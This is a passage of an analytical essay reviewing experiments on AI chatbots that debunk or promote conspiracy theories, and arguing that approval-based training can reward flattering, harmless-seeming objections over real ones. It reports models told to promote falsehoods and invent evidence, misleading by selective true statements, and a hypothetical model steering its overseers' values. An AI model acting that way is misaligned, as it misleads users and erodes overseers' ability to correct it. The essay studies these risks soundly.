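In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers of problems with the data in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 study, which found that talking to an AI chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a coding error had added to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the accompanying abstract still reports a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction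 Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. However, most participants still believed their theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, in which the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the longings behind such beliefs remain.

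Later experiments suggest that the conversations worked mainly because of the evidence the AI presented. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Most changes made little difference, but the effect vanished when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. It also found larger effects among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to consider evidence against one's own views, so the wish to be challenged may help. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

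A harsh manner doesn't seem to help. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, David Rand described unpublished experiments in which a condescending AI was somewhat less effective than a neutral or affirming one.

The AI can sometimes weaken a belief without decisive evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and of the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, belief fell about 7 points more than it did among people who discussed something irrelevant. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge a suspicion. It could ask similar questions of someone with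 a moral conviction or an untested plan.

Changing some core beliefs seems to take much more than a short conversation. Brief corrections have mostly failed to restore Republicans' confidence in American elections. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 871 Republican participants about 24 lessons on claims of fraud from both parties, with an AI tutor to explain the material. The others studied the branches of government. The lessons on fraud raised confidence in the 2020 election by 10.9 points out of 100, and by 15.2 among those who started out sceptical. The effects lasted at least two weeks, and a rating collected after a single answer would not have captured most of this change.

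People can evidently change their minds about core beliefs when they hear good reasons. But the researchers had instructed the debunking AIs to argue against those beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, they told GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" people, and nobody had trained it on believers' approval of its arguments. The experiments therefore don't show that an AI seeking people's approval would raise good objections. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that commercial chatbots are also meant to produce answers people like, and that it is unclear how far they will correct people.

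### Good and bad arguments

If people recognise good arguments, bad arguments should persuade them less. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their study, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the AI argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the results of the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards.

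| What researchers measured | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Strength of the AI's arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1–7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against the theories, and people rated its arguments as *stronger* when it was mostly defending falsehoods. Training on these ratings would have favoured the misleading AI. A second experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. However, the paper also reports an analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI argued as instructed. In that analysis, the AI that argued *against* the theories got the higher overall rating. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, so it would be unwise to rely on which side got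 the better ratings. People were not good at penalising misleading arguments in any of the analyses.

Participants showed some signs of discernment. The AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued in favour. After the misleading conversation, researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. People seem to judge better when they have heard both sides, although here the researchers had also told them which side to distrust.

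Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them largely intact. But even the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations made people believe the theories more, because an AI can mislead by selecting and arranging true statements. A performative challenge may also be entirely true. If an AI criticizes only the unreadable font on page four of a document, a fact-checker would confirm the criticism without checking what it left out.

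That omission is the main difficulty for the third premise. The founder can recognise the trial result as a good objection only if somebody mentions it. An answer about fonts gives her no better objection to compare it with, and she may be satisfied that the AI has looked for problems and found some.

The usual way of collecting ratings helps because evaluators compare two answers. If one mentions the trial and the other only the fonts, the evaluator doesn't have to find the flaw alone. Evaluators don't have to be very discerning either. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, training at an optimisation pressure of 4 would more than double the ratio of real to performative challenges if evaluators chose the real challenge 55% of the time, and more than halve it if they chose it 45% of the time. But if neither answer mentions the trial, their ability to recognise a good objection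 makes no difference.

### From ratings to behaviour

The fourth premise is correct but limited. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create one. So if evaluators consistently gave the best-founded objection the highest rating, training should make such objections more common. But if they give hard truths lower ratings because they hurt, training will favour harmless objections, as in the example of the three answers to the founder.

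A model also has to work out which objection is best founded, and it learns this poorly from approval. It can learn it from other parts of its training, such as problems whose answers a program can check. A developer can also tell the model to challenge false premises, and a short instruction to do so worked well in tests of Gemini.

A model may know the evidence and still not use it. In the last of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did so. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a commercial model can keep to the evidence even when told not to, although the experiment doesn't show what in its training made the difference.

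### Changing what the reward measures

Developers could make up for evaluators' weaknesses by changing who rates an answer, when they rate it and what they have to judge.

The simplest change is to ask people for their ratings later. A founder who hates an answer on Monday may see by Friday that it was right. But waiting also gives her time to think of excuses for dismissing it, and some people never come back. Costello, Rabb and colleagues invited participants in the Kirk experiment to a second survey about a month later, and found some evidence that whether people returned depended on which conversation they had had and what they believed afterwards. If people who resent an objection are less likely to return, the later ratings will overrepresent those who minded it less.

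A developer could instead ask people who don't share the belief. An investor with no stake in the app could see that criticism of the fonts misses the point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, and rebalancing the data so that the pressure to agree isn't greatest where users need correction. But outsiders know less about the plan, so they may reward an objection that the founder has already answered. They also have their own core beliefs. An investor who is convinced that all subscription apps fail would reward an attack on the founder's belief even if 31 of the 40 users had subscribed. A mixed panel would cancel out some of these prejudices but keep any that all its members share.

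Raters might choose more carefully if they had to defend their choices. In the experiment with four newer models, people also wrote social media posts about their conspiracy theory. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, they raised private belief by more than 20 points, but the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by less than 9. People seem to have stricter standards for what they say in public. But raters who must defend their choices may also avoid rewarding a sound objection to a popular belief.

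None of this makes a rater look for what an answer leaves out. To make the reward account for omissions, a developer could ask a well-informed opponent which of the user's beliefs they would attack, and reward the AI for choosing the same one. The founder's opponent might be an investor who read her plan and turned it down. For a man who thinks doctors must never help a patient to die, it could be a doctor who has thought hard about the subject and disagrees. The opponent should choose before seeing the AI's answer and be free to say there is no serious objection.

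Having informed opponents pick which belief to challenge addresses the choice of target most directly, but nobody can find enough of them for millions of conversations. A language model could take their place, though it might avoid the same subjects as the original AI if it had the same training. Human opponents may also pick the belief they most enjoy attacking.

A developer can score an AI against later events, which don't depend on anyone's feelings. The AI could state the probability that enough customers will pay for a founder's app, and the developer could deduct the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting 1 if they pay and 0 if they don't. If they don't, an AI that said 5% loses 0.0025 points and one that said 90% to please the founder loses 0.81. Somebody else has to choose the questions, or the AI could stick to trivial ones, such as whether she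 will change the font. The answer may also take years, and if she heeds the warning and abandons the app, nobody will find out whether the AI was right. This scoring can't test moral beliefs, because no event will settle whether assisted dying is wrong.

Rewarding an AI for changing people's minds would be a poor way to prevent performative challenge. The AI that promoted conspiracy theories changed minds about as well as the one that debunked them, so the reward would encourage manipulation. It would also favour attacks on loosely held beliefs rather than core ones. Stagnaro and colleagues gave their participants an incentive to learn the facts and made it clear that there was none for changing their beliefs. A developer could similarly reward an AI when users can afterwards explain the best case against their belief, whether or not they accept it. Someone other than the AI would have to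 decide what that case is, which again requires an informed opponent.

### Overseers who want to be corrected

The same argument matters on a larger scale when the evaluators are overseers deciding what an AI should value. They may know that some of their values are mistaken and hope the AI will help them find out which.

In the 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The designers wouldn't have to settle the AI's goals in advance. The AI's behaviour would improve as the overseer's judgement improved, and the overseer could use AI systems to help judge actions.

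This is a favourable case for the four premises. After enough thought, an overseer would presumably disapprove of an AI that had hidden the overseer's worst mistake, so an AI that predicted this correctly would point the mistake out. In practice, though, developers have to train on ratings that overseers give after limited thought, perhaps with help from a model trained on similar ratings. If that model has learned to avoid a subject, the overseers may overlook it even if they think at length about everything else.

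Suppose a company's overseers believe that users who keep coming back to a chatbot must be benefiting from it. Much of the company's training depends on this belief, and so does its revenue, but its own surveys suggest many of the heaviest users are worse off. Every month, the overseers ask the model to criticise the principles they train it on. It raises 10 objections in January and 40 in June, and they accept 30 of the 40. The objections concern ambiguous wording, clashing examples and an outdated rule about medical advice. A chart of objections raised and accepted would make correction appear to be speeding up, although none of the objections challenged the belief about returning users. The overseers might also become more confident in that belief after each review that left it unchallenged.

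*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes mathematically how people and an AI could become stuck in this way. In its model, each person keeps receiving independent but imprecise evidence about some quantity, and also consults an AI that forms its opinion from everyone else's. People treat the AI's opinion as fresh evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The outcome depends on

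n × λ₁ × λ₂

where n is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the product is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, they settle confidently on something false. With 100 people and λ₁ at 0.1, raising λ₂ from 0.08 to 0.12 takes the product from 0.8 to 1.2, which is enough to change the outcome.

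Performative challenge could raise λ₂. People would probably discount an AI if they knew it was repeating their own views, but one that keeps objecting seems to have views of its own. The paper doesn't model this, and its other evidence doesn't show that real groups are near the threshold. In its simulations, 100 AI agents consulted an AI adviser and ended up close to one extreme on each of four topics, but they had no new evidence that could have moved them back. In real conversations, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over time among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users.

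The overseers would learn more from their monthly reviews if they recorded how much each objection would force them to change. They could also plant a flawed principle among the real ones and run the swap test on it. If the model objected to the planted principle only when they said they would happily drop it, they would know not to take its silence about their real principles as a sign that those principles are sound.

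They would also have reason to be wary of a model that was very good at changing their values. If its own values were bad, it could present a harmful change as a brave challenge, and the conspiracy experiments suggest people may find a misleading case at least as convincing as a sound one. It would be safer to reward the model for raising an objection than for winning the argument, and to leave the decision to people who have also heard the best reply to the objection.
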